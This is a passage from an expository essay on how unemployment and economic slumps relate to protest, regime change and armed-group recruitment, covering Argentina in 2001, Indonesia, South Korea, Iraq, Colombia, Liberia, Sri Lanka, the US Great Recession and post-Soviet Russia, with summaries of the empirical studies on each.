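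The resulting organisations became known as piqueteros, after their pickets. A group would block a road, and officials would offer it food or places on the programme to clear it. The group then gave some of these to participants and used the rest for soup kitchens and other local services, according to *Institutional Strengthening in a Receding Movement* (Perez, 2018), which draws on interviews with 153 activists. In Marienthal, too, the organisations that kept their members after the factory closed were those that offered a financial benefit.

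Lodola found that provinces with more protests by the unemployed received a larger share of Plan Trabajar, though not in every year. If protesting won people places on Plan Trabajar, a small and discretionary programme may have led to more protest. But Garay's argument explains the movement's growth better than its origin, because the first roadblock in Cutral Có took place in the year the programme began.

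The roadblocks usually caused no deaths, but police sometimes attacked them. More than ten people died at piquetero demonstrations between 1997 and 2002, according to Perez.

### The recession and the freeze on bank deposits

Argentina's economy began to shrink in the second half of 1998. Since 1991 the government had guaranteed that one peso was worth one US dollar, so it couldn't devalue to help exporters, even after Brazil devalued in January 1999. Fernando de la Rúa, who became president in December 1999, tried to reassure lenders through austerity. In 2000 his government limited the number of people on Plan Trabajar. *Garay 2007* (2014), a reader's notes on Garay's article, reports that new associations formed in response and many groups began to coordinate their protests nationally. In July 2001 the government cut public-sector wages and many pensions by 13 per cent.

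By late 2001 savers feared that the peso would lose its value and were emptying their accounts. On 1 December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. Argentines called this the *corralito*, or little pen.

The freeze angered savers and also hurt people without savings. More than half of Argentina's workers had informal jobs, and most of them were paid in cash. When account holders ran short of banknotes, they stopped paying street sellers, cleaners and odd-job men. Much of this lost work did not appear in the unemployment figures.

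### Looting, party brokers and absent police

Crowds began looting food shops in several provincial cities in mid-December, and by the 19th the looting had reached the suburbs of Buenos Aires. According to Auyero's *Scrutinizing the Gray Zones*, almost 300 shops and supermarkets were looted in about a week, and 34 people were reported dead. Later counts, which include people killed at the political protests, usually give 39 deaths.

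Poverty alone doesn't explain where the looting took place. The northern province of Formosa and the Buenos Aires suburb of Florencio Varela are both very poor, but neither had any recorded looting. *The dynamics of collective violence*, by Auyero and his fellow sociologist Timothy Moran, examined 289 episodes to find out what else mattered. They recorded whether police were present, whether the shop was a small local store or part of a chain, and whether party brokers were there. Brokers are neighbourhood organisers who hand out food, medicine and jobs for a party. Here they worked mostly for the Peronists, who were then in opposition nationally but governed Buenos Aires province.

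Police tended to guard the large supermarkets and were often absent when crowds attacked small shops, where brokers were more likely to be present. Auyero's interviews suggest that brokers mostly spread the word about where looting would happen and whether police would intervene. This could draw hungry residents into a crowd, because people are less afraid to loot when they expect many others to come and no one to stop them.

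Other scholars object that Auyero blames the Peronists too much and gives the looters too little credit for acting on their own. The data can't settle this. They come largely from newspapers, and a broker who lived nearby might have joined a crowd that was already there. Police might have been absent because of a political decision or a shortage of officers. It is also unclear how many looters were unemployed.

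### How the president fell

On the evening of 19 December de la Rúa announced a state of siege, which suspended some constitutional rights. Within minutes people in Buenos Aires, many from middle-class districts, were banging pots and pans on their balconies and in the streets. Thousands walked to the square in front of the presidential palace, and the economy minister, Domingo Cavallo, resigned that night. On the 20th police tried to clear the square and killed five people in the city centre. De la Rúa asked the Peronists to join a government of national unity, but they refused. He resigned that evening and left the palace by helicopter.

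Savers and the unemployed therefore contributed to his fall in different ways. The piqueteros had shown for five years that the government gave way to disruption, and Perez counts them among the main protagonists of the late 2001 protests. Looting by poor people led to the state of siege. The freeze and the state of siege then brought people who mostly still had jobs onto the streets, and their protest in the centre of the capital began the final crisis.

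The unemployment rate can't explain why this happened in 2001. It was 18.3 per cent that October, slightly lower than the 18.4 per cent of May 1995, when President Carlos Menem won re-election with half the vote. In 1995 the rise in unemployment was recent, inflation was low and people could withdraw their savings. By 2001 the recession was in its fourth year. De la Rúa was also much weaker than Menem had been. His vice-president had resigned in 2000 over a bribery scandal, and the Peronists had won control of Congress in October 2001.

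Congress chose his successors under the existing rules. Adolfo Rodríguez Saá, a Peronist governor, announced that Argentina would stop paying its debts, then lost his party's support and resigned after a week. On 1 January 2002 Congress chose Eduardo Duhalde, the fifth man to hold the presidency in less than two weeks, counting two who filled in briefly. In June 2002 police killed two piqueteros in Avellaneda, near Buenos Aires, and the outcry led Duhalde to bring forward the presidential election. Néstor Kirchner took office in May 2003.

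The army did not intervene. It had seized power six times since 1930, but its last dictatorship had ended in defeat in the Falklands War and trials for murder and torture. The Peronist opposition didn't need a coup, since it had a majority in Congress and could take power under the constitution. Germany's largest opposition party in 1932, by contrast, wanted to abolish the country's constitution.

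### Plan Jefes y Jefas

Duhalde's government devalued the peso, and the share of people below the poverty line rose from 37 per cent in October 2001 to 58 per cent a year later. The government's main response was Plan Jefes y Jefas de Hogar Desocupados, which paid 150 pesos a month, about half of average monthly income per person, to unemployed heads of household with children under 18 or disabled dependants. In return, they had to do 20 hours a week of community work, training or schooling. About two million households were receiving the payment by late 2002. The programme initially cost less than 1 per cent of national output, according to Kostzer's *Argentina* (2008).

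Galasso and Ravallion (2003), in *Social Protection in a Crisis*, evaluated Argentina's Plan Jefes y Jefas for the World Bank, which had helped to pay for the program. They compared participants with similar people who had applied but were not yet receiving money. This is better than a comparison with non-applicants because both groups had wanted to join. The comparison could still be misleading if officials had admitted the worst-hit applicants first, but they found little sign of this in the survey data.

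Household income fell by about 150 pesos a month among participants and by about 250 in the comparison group. Participants gave up other earnings worth roughly a third of the payment. The programme had little effect on overall poverty, but without it another 10 per cent of participants would have been unable to afford enough food.

Officials couldn't reliably check who was unemployed because so many jobs were informal. About a third of participants didn't meet even a loose version of the rules, and most people who did meet them received nothing. Even so, about half of participants came from the poorest fifth of the population.

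The government's statistics office had assumed that every participant would otherwise have been unemployed, and credited the programme with lowering the unemployment rate by 5.8 percentage points. Galasso and Ravallion estimated that only 26 per cent would have been unemployed. Another 23 per cent, mostly women, would not have been looking for work, and the rest would have had another job. The unemployment rate in October 2002 was 17.8 per cent. On these estimates, it would have been 20.3 per cent without the programme, which is 2.5 points higher but still below the May peak of 21.5 per cent.

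Galasso and Ravallion did not study whether the payments reduced unrest. Roadblocks peaked in 2002, the year the programme expanded, and then declined, but the economy also began to recover. Perez attributes the movement's decline to new jobs, a loss of public sympathy and Kirchner's success in bringing some piqueteros into his coalition. Piqueteros organised about four in five roadblocks between 1997 and 2004, but only one in five by 2006–07. By then, unions, landowners and environmentalists had adopted the method.

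### Indonesia: falling wages and rising prices

President Suharto had ruled Indonesia since the late 1960s. The rupiah fell from about 2,400 per US dollar in mid-1997 to more than 15,000 at its weakest in 1998. Companies that had borrowed in dollars couldn't repay their debts, and many building sites and factories closed.

Indonesia's labour force survey nevertheless shows a rise in open unemployment of less than one percentage point between 1997 and 1998. The country had no unemployment insurance, so few people who lost a job could afford to be without work. Many sold goods in the street or went back to farming, and agriculture gained several million workers. Most Indonesians who became poorer were still working, but food prices roughly doubled in 1998 and real wages fell by about a third.

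Indonesia is therefore a poor example of mass unemployment bringing down a government, though writers often cite it as one. Many people lost their jobs, but a family whose real wages had fallen by a third had as much reason to protest as one whose breadwinner had moved from a factory to a market stall.

### The May riots and the end of Suharto's rule

Students began to protest on their campuses in early 1998, months into the crisis. On 4 May the government sharply raised fuel prices as part of an agreement with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and riots broke out in the city of Medan. On 12 May security forces shot dead four students at Trisakti University in Jakarta. Over the next three days crowds burned and looted large parts of the capital. The security forces counted fewer than 500 dead, while a group of volunteers counted about 1,200. Most died in burning shopping centres, and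 many of those were poor people who had gone in to loot.

Rioters singled out the shops and homes of ethnic Chinese, and some men raped Chinese women. A fact-finding team appointed by the next government verified 52 rapes. Ethnic Chinese were about 3 per cent of the population, but they owned many of the shops where people saw prices rising, and a few Chinese tycoons were close to Suharto. Earlier in the year officials had blamed the crisis on hoarders and speculators, which many people understood to mean the Chinese. As with the Danatbank in Germany, people blamed an economic loss on a group they were already prejudiced against.

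Hardship and prejudice alone don't explain the pattern of the violence. Solo, in central Java, had severe riots, but in Yogyakarta, about 60 kilometres away, hundreds of thousands of people marched peacefully on 20 May. In Jakarta, soldiers and police were absent from many of the areas that burned. The fact-finding team reported that organised groups had started some of the riots. It called for an investigation of senior officers, including Suharto's son-in-law, General Prabowo Subianto, who has denied any part in the riots. Nobody has proved who, if anyone, planned the violence.

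Suharto fell when his allies abandoned him. Students occupied the parliament building from 18 May, and the army let them stay. The speaker of parliament, a longtime loyalist, called on Suharto to resign the same day. On 20 May, fourteen ministers refused to serve in a new cabinet, and the next day Suharto handed power to his vice-president, B. J. Habibie. Habibie freed the press and allowed new parties, and in June 1999 Indonesia held its first free parliamentary election since 1955.

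The political scientist Thomas Pepinsky offered an explanation for this split in his 2009 book *Economic Crises and the Breakdown of Authoritarian Regimes*. Suharto depended on two groups of business owners who wanted opposite things when the currency collapsed. Most of the major ethnic Chinese business owners could move their money abroad and wanted to remain free to do so. Indigenous business owners and companies linked to the army had assets they couldn't move, and wanted cheap credit and controls to keep money in the country. The government changed course repeatedly and lost the support of both groups.

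Pepinsky compared Indonesia with Malaysia, where Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad relied on Malay business owners and Malay voters. Both groups could accept lower interest rates and controls on money leaving the country, which Mahathir introduced in September 1998. He survived large protests that autumn and governed until 2003. The comparison is strong because the crisis reached both countries at about the same time, but Malaysia's slump was much milder, with output falling by about 7 per cent and inflation staying low. The split in Suharto's coalition probably mattered a great deal, but Suharto might have managed it if Indonesia's losses had been as small.

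### South Korea: an election, a labour pact and wider insurance

South Korea was a much clearer case of sudden job loss. Its unemployment rate rose from about 2 per cent in the autumn of 1997 to almost 9 per cent in February 1999, when nearly 1.8 million people were out of work. Most Koreans had come to expect steady growth and secure jobs, so on Davies's theory the country was at risk of revolt.

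South Korea already had a presidential election scheduled for 18 December 1997, two weeks after the government agreed to an IMF rescue. Voters elected Kim Dae-jung, whom earlier military governments had imprisoned and sentenced to death. It was the first time power had passed peacefully to the opposition. People who blamed the government for the crisis could therefore vote it out at once, which Indonesians could not do. Kim had also long been popular with workers, so he could ask more of the unions than his predecessor.

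In January 1998 Kim brought unions, employers and the government together in a commission, which reached a pact the next month. The unions accepted that companies could lay off workers for urgent business reasons. In return they gained new rights, including teachers' right to form unions, and a promise of more spending on the unemployed. A few days later, delegates of the more radical union federation rejected the pact and the federation's leaders resigned, but the federation called off its planned general strike.

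Conflict continued at individual companies. When Hyundai Motor tried to dismiss about 1,500 workers in Ulsan that summer, strikers occupied the factory for more than a month, with thousands of riot police outside. After the government mediated, the company settled for 277 dismissals and put many other workers on unpaid leave.

Unemployment insurance had existed only since 1995 and covered companies with at least 30 employees when the crisis began. By October 1998 the government had extended it to companies of every size, but workers first had to pay in for a minimum period, so only about one unemployed person in ten received benefits that year. Temporary public jobs reached more people, and many families lived on savings and severance pay.

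It is hard to tell which of these measures kept the peace, especially because the economy grew by about 11 per cent in 1999 and unemployment fell quickly. A longer slump would have put more strain on the pact. Despite the calm, people suffered a good deal in private, and the suicide rate rose by about 40 per cent in 1998.

### Downturns and regime change in larger samples

Most economic crises have political results more like Korea's than Indonesia's. In a study of 93 economic crises by Minxin Pei and David Adesnik, the great majority did not lead to regime change, and many did not even lead to a change of government (summarised in Carnegie Endowment, 2009).

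Whether downturns make regime change more likely is a separate question, and the findings conflict. Gasiorowski (1995), in *Economic Crisis and Political Regime Change*, studied the 97 largest countries of the developing world and found that downturns made democracies more likely to break down but didn't make dictatorships more likely to become democracies. But Burke and Leigh, in *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?*, studied 154 countries between 1963 and 2007 and found that downturns made moves towards democracy more likely and had no reliable effect on moves away from it.

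Burke and Leigh illustrate their result with a simple model based on opportunity cost. A citizen under a dictatorship decides whether to protest. The expected net benefit is

B = pβΔD − (1 − p)C(g),

where p is the probability of political change if the citizen protests, βΔD is the value of the extra freedom, and C is the cost of protesting in vain, which rises with economic growth, g. As an invented example, let p be 0.2 and the extra freedom be worth 10. If C is 4 in a normal year, then B = 2 − 3.2 = −1.2, and the citizen stays at home. If a slump lowers C to 2, then B = 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, and the citizen protests.

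The model leaves out much of what happened in Indonesia. It has a single citizen, so it does not account for how protesters organise. It also assumes that the ruler always gives way to a strong protest, whereas Suharto resigned only after his ministers had deserted him.

Political trouble can itself cause a slump, so Burke and Leigh used only the part of growth that they could predict from rainfall, temperature and world commodity prices, which dictators do not control. The main result, reported in Good Authority's *Drought and Democratization* (2010), is that if a recession lowers growth by 6 percentage points, the chance of significant democratic reform in the next year rises by 8 percentage points. This is a large effect, since such reforms began in only about 4 per cent of the years in their sample.

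The estimate is fragile. Burke and Leigh's web appendix implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 16 points. The weather and price data explain only about 1 per cent of the variation in growth, and such weak predictors can make estimates unreliable. Commodity prices alone give an effect close to zero, although they predict growth even less well. An ordinary comparison of growth and reform, without the weather or prices, gives an effect of only about half a point. Weather may also affect politics other than through growth, for example if heavy rain keeps protesters at home.

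Research on Africa supports the main finding, though it relies on rainfall too. *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, by Brückner and Ciccone, found that in 41 countries south of the Sahara, a 5 per cent fall in income caused by low rainfall raised the probability of democratisation by about 7 percentage points. Low rainfall had no effect on moves from democracy to autocracy. *Democratic Tipping Points* (Ciccone, 2018) found that dictatorships in the world's most agricultural countries were more likely to be democracies ten years after poor rains, so these slumps may do more than bring forward a change that was coming anyway.

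It may take a longer slump to endanger a democracy. In a study of democratic breakdown between the world wars, Møller and Schmotz found that longer-term economic developments mattered but the previous year's performance did not. This agrees with the interwar evidence on extremist votes. Regime type may also affect how deep a slump becomes. *Political Institutions and Output Collapses*, which covers 123 developing countries, reports that collapses in output are more likely to deepen under autocracy. Some dictatorships may therefore fall after deep slumps partly because they handled the slumps badly.

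It is uncertain how far this applies to layoffs in an industrial economy. A drought lowers farm incomes and raises food prices, but few farmers become officially unemployed. In the less agricultural half of the countries Burke and Leigh studied, the estimated effect was somewhat smaller and no longer statistically significant, but too imprecise to show that those countries differed from the rest.

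## Unemployment and recruitment into armed groups

A district's unemployment rate is a poor guide to how many attacks will happen there, although lost earnings have increased fighting in some wars where armed groups were already recruiting. Governments fighting rebels often try to create jobs because they believe young men with work won't take up arms. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2009) reports that most aid spending meant to reduce political violence is based on this belief.

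The main studies measure quite different things, so their results can't simply be added together.

| Place and period | Measure of work or income | Measure of violence or recruitment | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines, 1997–2009 | Local unemployment rate | Attacks on government and allied forces | Higher unemployment, fewer attacks |
| Colombia, 1988–2005 | World prices of coffee, oil and other exports | Attacks, clashes and war deaths | More violence when coffee fell or oil rose |
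| Liberia, after the civil wars | An offer of farm training and supplies | Illegal work, interest in fighting abroad | Less of both among men who accepted |
| Sri Lanka, 1971 | Schooling and jobs of arrested suspects | Suspected part in an uprising | No comparison group |
| United States, 2005–2013 | State unemployment rate | Number of anti-democratic groups | Higher unemployment, more groups |

The table excludes the best-known example, the dismissal of the Iraqi army in 2003, because it affected the whole country at once, which makes its consequences very hard to measure.

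### The dismissal of the Iraqi army

American-led forces took Baghdad in April 2003. L. Paul Bremer, the American diplomat who ran the occupation, arrived on 12 May and soon issued two orders that put a great many Iraqis out of work. The first, on 16 May, barred the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from public jobs and dismissed full party members from the top three layers of management in ministries, universities, hospitals and state companies. American intelligence agencies had estimated that a ban on the top four ranks would affect about 20,000 people, most of them Sunni Arabs.

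A week later the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Dissolution of Entities* (2003) abolished the defence ministry, the armed forces, the intelligence services and several militias. In a memo to Washington four days earlier, Bremer had written that the defence ministry alone employed about 400,000 people. He proposed to give most of them a single payment of a month's salary. Officers ranked colonel or above would get nothing unless they could show they had not been senior party members. Bremer recognised the danger of leaving people with no money, and warned of discontent, terrorism and crime if the authority also cut off military pensions. He expected the payments to be late because the authority had no lists of employees.

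American planners had intended to keep the army and use it for reconstruction, partly to avoid having to "put a lot of unemployed people on the street", as a former reconstruction official says in Fox News' *Pentagon Plans for Iraq Army Dissolved in Chaos*. The new army was to have only 40,000 soldiers by the end of 2004.

The figure of 400,000 probably overstates how many people lost a livelihood. *Iraq* (2003), from the military news site StrategyPage, describes most of the soldiers as badly paid conscripts who were eager to go home, and puts the number of career soldiers at about 80,000.

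Former soldiers soon began to protest, and on 18 June American troops shot two of them dead in Baghdad. Most of the Iraqi politicians Bremer consulted wanted to pay the ex-soldiers regularly to reduce the threat they posed. On 23 June, a month after dissolving the army, the authority announced the payments. Nearly 250,000 men were to receive between $50 and $150 a month, according to a passage from the Iraqi politician Ali Allawi's history of the occupation, posted on the website 911plus. The scheme later had problems when banks took over the payments and money ran short. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported a series of further protests over back pay, most of them peaceful.

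People disagree about how much these orders fed the insurgency. Bremer's predecessor Jay Garner and the CIA's station chief in Baghdad had urged Bremer to soften the first order, arguing that it would needlessly create enemies. Bremer later argued that the army had already dissolved itself, since the soldiers had deserted and looters had stripped the barracks. He also argued that recalling its mostly Sunni officers would have alienated the Shia and the Kurds. Former officers did become important in the insurgency. Samir al-Khlifawi, a former air force colonel, later helped plan the expansion of the Islamic State group.

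But few of the dismissed soldiers can have joined the fighting early on. In November 2003 the American commander for the region, General John Abizaid, estimated that there were no more than 5,000 active fighters. Even if all of them had been former soldiers, they would have been only one in 80 of the 400,000, or one in 16 of the career soldiers. The early fighting was heaviest in Sunni areas, while many of the conscripts were Shia who had gone home to the south and were just as short of work. Some Shia did fight the occupation in 2004, after the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr had built a militia.

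Unlike most people who lose their jobs, the Iraqi army officers who lost their pay and rank in 2003 had the skills and contacts that an armed group needs. They knew how to use weapons and where the army had stored them, and they knew one another. Their case is therefore a poor guide to what laid-off clerks or machinists might do.

### Unemployment and attacks in three wars

Berman and colleagues set out the usual theory in a simple model. Everyone who might join an insurgency has a threshold wage, above which he prefers ordinary work. If N is the number of such people, w is the going wage and F(w) is the share of them whose threshold is below that wage, then

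number of insurgents = N × (1 − F(w)).

Suppose a district has 10,000 potential recruits, and 98 per cent of them would rather work for $10 a day than join an insurgency. That leaves 200 volunteers. If a slump cuts the wage to $6 and only 96 per cent still prefer to work, the number of volunteers doubles to 400. But the extra volunteers make little difference if the group has explosives and safe houses for only 200 men. The usual theory also tends to assume that fighting is full-time and requires little skill, and neither is always true.

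To test the theory, Berman and colleagues combined records of attacks on government and allied forces with surveys of unemployment. For Iraq, they had records of 148,546 attacks between February 2004 and December 2007, and surveys of 99 districts in 2004, 2005 and 2007. They also studied about 365 Afghan districts in 2008 and 2009, and 78 Philippine provinces in seven years between 1997 and 2006. They compared each place with itself over time so that lasting differences in religion or terrain could not distort the results.

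Higher unemployment went with fewer attacks in all three countries. The Iraqi and Afghan results are fairly uncertain on their own, but by combining all three, Berman and colleagues reject with about 98 per cent confidence the idea that attacks rise with unemployment, even on cautious assumptions about how independent the results are. They found no reliable link in either direction between unemployment and insurgent attacks that killed civilians.

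In Sadr City and two other large districts of Baghdad, attacks fell as unemployment rose between 2004 and 2005, then increased as unemployment fell between 2005 and 2007. But the working paper's estimate of how much unemployment reduced attacks in Iraq can't be right as stated, because it implies that a rise in unemployment from 10 to 11 per cent would prevent three times as many attacks as the average district had.

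There are three main explanations for the pattern. Checkpoints and blast walls stop goods and customers as well as bombers, so they reduce both attacks and jobs. Soldiers also buy information about insurgents, and the same budget buys more of it when people are poor. Finally, rebels may fight hardest over prosperous places because there is more to take.

Berman and colleagues looked for evidence for the first two explanations by examining how precisely insurgents attacked. Insurgents usually try not to kill civilians, because doing so might lead others to inform on them. In Iraq, an average of 92 per cent of attacks on coalition and government forces killed no civilians. If patrols or informers make it risky to wait near a bomb and set it off by hand, insurgents may switch to bombs with sensors, which are more likely to kill the wrong people, especially in a crowded city. In densely populated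 parts of both Iraq and the Philippines, higher unemployment was associated with less precise attacks. This fits both explanations but can't distinguish between them, and it has no bearing on the third.

Berman and colleagues acknowledge that their findings don't mean that creating jobs causes violence. If checkpoints close businesses, the unemployment rate partly reflects the number of checkpoints, which could hide a real effect of unemployment on recruitment. The study also can't settle the dispute about Bremer's decision to dissolve the Iraqi army, because its first Iraqi survey took place almost a year later.

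### Coffee and oil in Colombia

World commodity prices avoid the problem with checkpoints because local security measures don't affect them. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) used these prices to study Colombia's civil war, which began in the 1960s. Left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries were both already recruiting when prices changed. Dube and Vargas counted guerrilla attacks, paramilitary attacks, clashes and war deaths in more than 950 municipalities between 1988 and 2005. They used rainfall and temperature to predict how much coffee each municipality grew, so that the fighting could not influence the measure.

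The price of coffee fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003. In Colombia's coffee-growing municipalities, this increased guerrilla attacks by 18 per cent, paramilitary attacks by 31 per cent, clashes by 22 per cent and deaths by 14 per cent, relative to municipalities that grew no coffee. An earlier draft of the study behind these figures put the four increases at 4 to 8 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Wages and hours of work also fell further in the coffee areas, as they should have if the opportunity-cost theory is right. Paramilitary groups generally paid their fighters and the largest guerrilla army, the FARC, did not, which may be why paramilitary attacks rose most. Armed groups that pay a wage, as Mexico's drug gangs also do, probably gain more from a slump than those that do not.

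Higher oil prices had the opposite effect. The price of oil rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005, which led to 14 per cent more paramilitary attacks in oil-producing municipalities. Kidnappings of politicians and community leaders also increased there. The oil industry employs few people but pays royalties to local governments, and Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model predicts more violence when an industry creates wealth without raising wages. Dube and Vargas found that coal and gold prices affected violence in the same way as oil prices, while sugar, banana, palm oil and tobacco prices affected it in the same way as coffee prices.

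A switch from coffee to coca, the raw material of cocaine, is unlikely to explain the result. Growing coca brings violence of its own, but satellite images showed no extra coca planting in the coffee areas.

The Colombian study is better evidence of cause and effect than the study of the three wars, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because Dube and Vargas measured lower wages and shorter hours, which the unemployment rate mostly doesn't reflect. Comparisons between countries have given mixed results. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman found that changes in export prices did not start new conflicts, while other researchers have used the same data to argue that falling prices do set off civil wars, especially in countries that export farm, forest or fishery products.

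### A trial with former fighters in Liberia

The Liberian study offers the most direct evidence on an individual's choice to join an armed group, because a lottery decided who received help. Blattman and Annan followed just over 1,100 men, many of them former fighters in the civil wars that ended in 2003. The men made a living from illegal mining or from rubber plantations they had occupied. Those who won a place received a few months of farm training and counselling at a residential centre, then about $125 worth of tools, seeds and other supplies.

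Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who had accepted a place were earning about $12 a month more, and spending about a fifth fewer hours on illegal work, than they would have without it, though they generally did not give up illegal work altogether. When war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire and commanders there were looking for Liberian mercenaries, the men who had been through the programme were less interested in going.

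Because of a problem with a supplier, about a third of the men had not received their second batch of supplies and were expecting cash instead. These men reduced their illegal work and their dealings with mercenary recruiters more than the others did. A man who left for the war risked missing the payment. The men who had to wait were not chosen by lottery, so this comparison is weaker than the main one, but it suggests that people are more likely to stay at home if they expect a payment than if they have already received it. Training without supplies seems to have achieved little.

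If the same is true elsewhere, a monthly stipend should prevent more violence than a single payment of the same total value. Bremer switched from a single payment to a monthly stipend in June 2003. However, men who doubt that the bank will pay them have less reason to wait for the next payment. India's public works programme creates a similar ongoing incentive by offering rural households work every year.

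The trial mostly measured what men reported about their own plans and contacts, not whether they fought. Many of the men had experience of war and knew former commanders, so recruiters could find them easily. Laid-off factory workers might have no interest in mercenary work, in which case a similar program could not reduce it.

### Educated and unemployed in Sri Lanka

Armed groups can also recruit people who have never had a job. On the night of 5 April 1971, members of the People's Liberation Front (JVP), a Marxist group, attacked dozens of police stations across Sri Lanka, then known as Ceylon. They held some rural areas for weeks before the army defeated them with foreign help. The official death toll was about 1,200, but other estimates reach 10,000 or more.

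Sri Lanka had introduced free education in the 1940s, and by the late 1960s far more young people were finishing secondary school than could find the office jobs they expected. More than half a million people were unemployed, and the rate was especially high among young people who had passed their school exams. Those taught only in Sinhala had little chance of getting the better private-sector jobs, which usually required English. This was a large gap between expectations and reality, in Gurr's sense, but it had built up over years rather than through sudden job losses.

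The anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere later analysed official records on about 10,000 detained suspects. They were overwhelmingly young, rural and Sinhalese, and fairly well educated. Such records are weak evidence that unemployment caused the revolt. The police had good reason to round up young men who fitted the description, and the records don't show how the suspects differed from educated, jobless people who did not join the revolt. Even if all 10,000 had been unemployed rebels, they would have been only about one in 50 of the country's unemployed.

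The JVP's leader, Rohana Wijeweera, had spent several years recruiting through a course of five political lectures, and his followers had been making bombs and collecting shotguns. As with the SA in Germany, the organisation existed before the violence began. Many JVP members had also campaigned for the left-wing coalition that won the 1970 election, and felt it had let them down.

### Anti-democratic groups in the Great Recession

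Evidence from rich countries at peace is scarcer. *Economic Conditions and the Rise of Anti-Democratic Extremism* (Crost, 2021) studied the American anti-government movement, often called the "patriot" movement, during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The Southern Poverty Law Center, an advocacy organisation that monitors extremists, counted 132 groups in the movement in 2005 and 1,096 in 2013. They included armed militias as well as small political parties and campaign groups such as the John Birch Society.

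Crost compared the 48 mainland states over those years to see whether the number of groups grew faster where unemployment rose more. The comparison allowed for nationwide changes, regional shocks, each state's own trend, and the possibility that white resentment of Barack Obama's election in 2008 had grown most in the states that happened to lose the most jobs. Each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with about two more groups in a state (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.6 to 3.4), compared with an average of 12.7 groups per state.

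The average state unemployment rate rose by 4.5 percentage points between 2007 and 2010. If each point added two groups in each of 48 states, this rise would account for about 430 groups, or more than 60 per cent of the actual increase of 679. The calculation assumes that a nationwide rise in unemployment has the same effect as a rise in one state relative to others, which is uncertain.

The number of groups rose with unemployment among men but not among women, and more with white unemployment than with black unemployment. Since most members of these groups are white men, this makes it more plausible that lost work was the cause. Crost found no effect before 2009, the year Obama took office. The effect also seemed to depend on existing prejudice. In states where people made more web searches for a racist slur, a one-point rise in unemployment added about 2.8 groups, compared with 0.4 elsewhere,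 although the difference is only weakly significant. Similarly, in Germany, the failure of the Danatbank helped the Nazis most in cities with a history of antisemitism.

The study counts groups, so it can't show how many people joined them or whether any of them attacked anyone. Each local chapter of a national organisation counts separately, and a chapter with six members counts as much as one with 200. Crost argues that the movement spread rather than merely splitting into smaller pieces, because the average state had groups in 2.4 counties in 2005 and in 13.1 by 2013. But a few committed people can start a chapter, so the number of chapters could rise sharply with little change in how many people support political violence.

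Some of these organisations later took part in violence. Members of the Oath Keepers, which was founded in 2009 and grew during the slump, joined the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. But when the political scientists Robert Pape and Keven Ruby examined the first 193 people arrested for entering the building or its grounds, they found that about nine in ten had no known link to a militia or similar group. Only about 9 per cent were unemployed.

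## The post-communist collapse and China's state-factory layoffs

The slump that followed the end of communist rule was far deeper than the one during which American militias grew. Russia's output fell by 40 per cent between 1991 and 1998, but Russian workers did not revolt. Chinese workers did not revolt either when state firms laid off about 28 million people around the turn of the century. In both countries, the unemployment figures left out much of the lost work, and people often had trouble deciding whom to blame for it.

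The transition was still violent. Tanks shelled the Russian parliament in 1993, and wars in Yugoslavia and the former Soviet Union killed more than 200,000 people.

### Russia's missing unemployment

In November 1991 the Russian labour minister, Alexander Shokhin, predicted that about 30 million workers would lose their jobs in the first year of market reform. Gimpelson and Kapeliushnikov (2011) write in *Labor Market Adjustment* that forecasts of 25 per cent unemployment were common. The next table gives their figures for what happened instead.

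| Measure | Change or level |
|---|---|
| Output, 1991–1998 | −40% |
| Employment, 1991–1998 | Just under −15% |
| Annual hours per worker, first five years | −12% |
| Real wages over the 1990s | −50% to −67%, depending on the price index |
| Registered unemployment, highest year | 3.6% (1996) |
| Surveyed unemployment, highest year | 13.3% (1998) |
| Workers with late wages, mid-1998 | About two-thirds |

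Employment fell by only about a third of a percentage point for each percentage point of lost output. Even if employment and hours had reached their lowest points at the same time, total work would have fallen by about 25 per cent (0.85 × 0.88 = 0.75), much less than output. Lower pay accounted for most of the remaining adjustment.

Surveyed unemployment in Russia took six years to pass 10 per cent, a slower rise than in any of the seven episodes compared earlier. Registered unemployment was never more than a third of the surveyed rate. IZA World of Labor's *The labor market in Russia, 2000–2017* attributes this gap partly to very low benefits, which gave people little reason to register. Wider definitions of unemployment barely changed the surveyed rate, although some economists had suspected that the survey also missed many jobless Russians. Most of the losses that the unemployment rate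 didn't capture fell on people who still had jobs.

### How firms kept workers without paying them

Russian employers could cut pay without announcing a cut. Prices rose faster than wages, and bonuses, which made up more than a quarter of the average wage bill, shrank when a firm did badly. Firms also paid late. In 1994 prices rose by about 10 per cent a month, so a wage paid six months late had lost 44 per cent of its value. By late 1998 the average worker with overdue wages was owed nearly five months' pay.

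In a typical year of the mid-1990s, firms also put between 8 and 15 per cent of workers on forced leave at some point, and a similar share worked short hours. The law entitled people on forced leave to partial pay, but employers often withheld it.

Layoffs were expensive because they required severance pay, while a worker who quit cost the firm nothing. Regional and local officials also pressed firms to avoid mass layoffs, and the national government saw high unemployment as politically dangerous. Employers therefore let low or unpaid wages drive people out. They laid off only 1 to 2.5 per cent of their workers each year, while 16 to 25 per cent officially left by choice.

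Gimpelson and Kapeliushnikov doubt that dependence on employers for housing, child care and medical treatment does much to explain why workers stayed, although this is a popular view. Their reason is that so many people changed jobs. Even in the worst years, firms hired the equivalent of 20 to 25 per cent of their workforce annually.

The way people left their jobs probably made protest harder. Workers in a mass layoff lose their jobs on the same day and know who ordered it, whereas workers who quit one at a time over several years have no single decision to oppose and less contact with one another.

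Families coped by growing food, trading in street markets, taking second jobs and borrowing from relatives. By the late 1990s households grew about nine-tenths of Russia's potatoes, mostly on small garden plots. But the British sociologist Simon Clarke found that the poorest households were less likely to work a plot, and that people with good main jobs were more likely to have a second one. These activities therefore supplemented family incomes but were not a safety net for people who had lost everything. *Wage arrears, poverty, and family survival strategies in Russia* (Desai and Idson, 1998) found that families with unpaid wages were still more likely to be poor.

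### Whom to blame for unpaid wages

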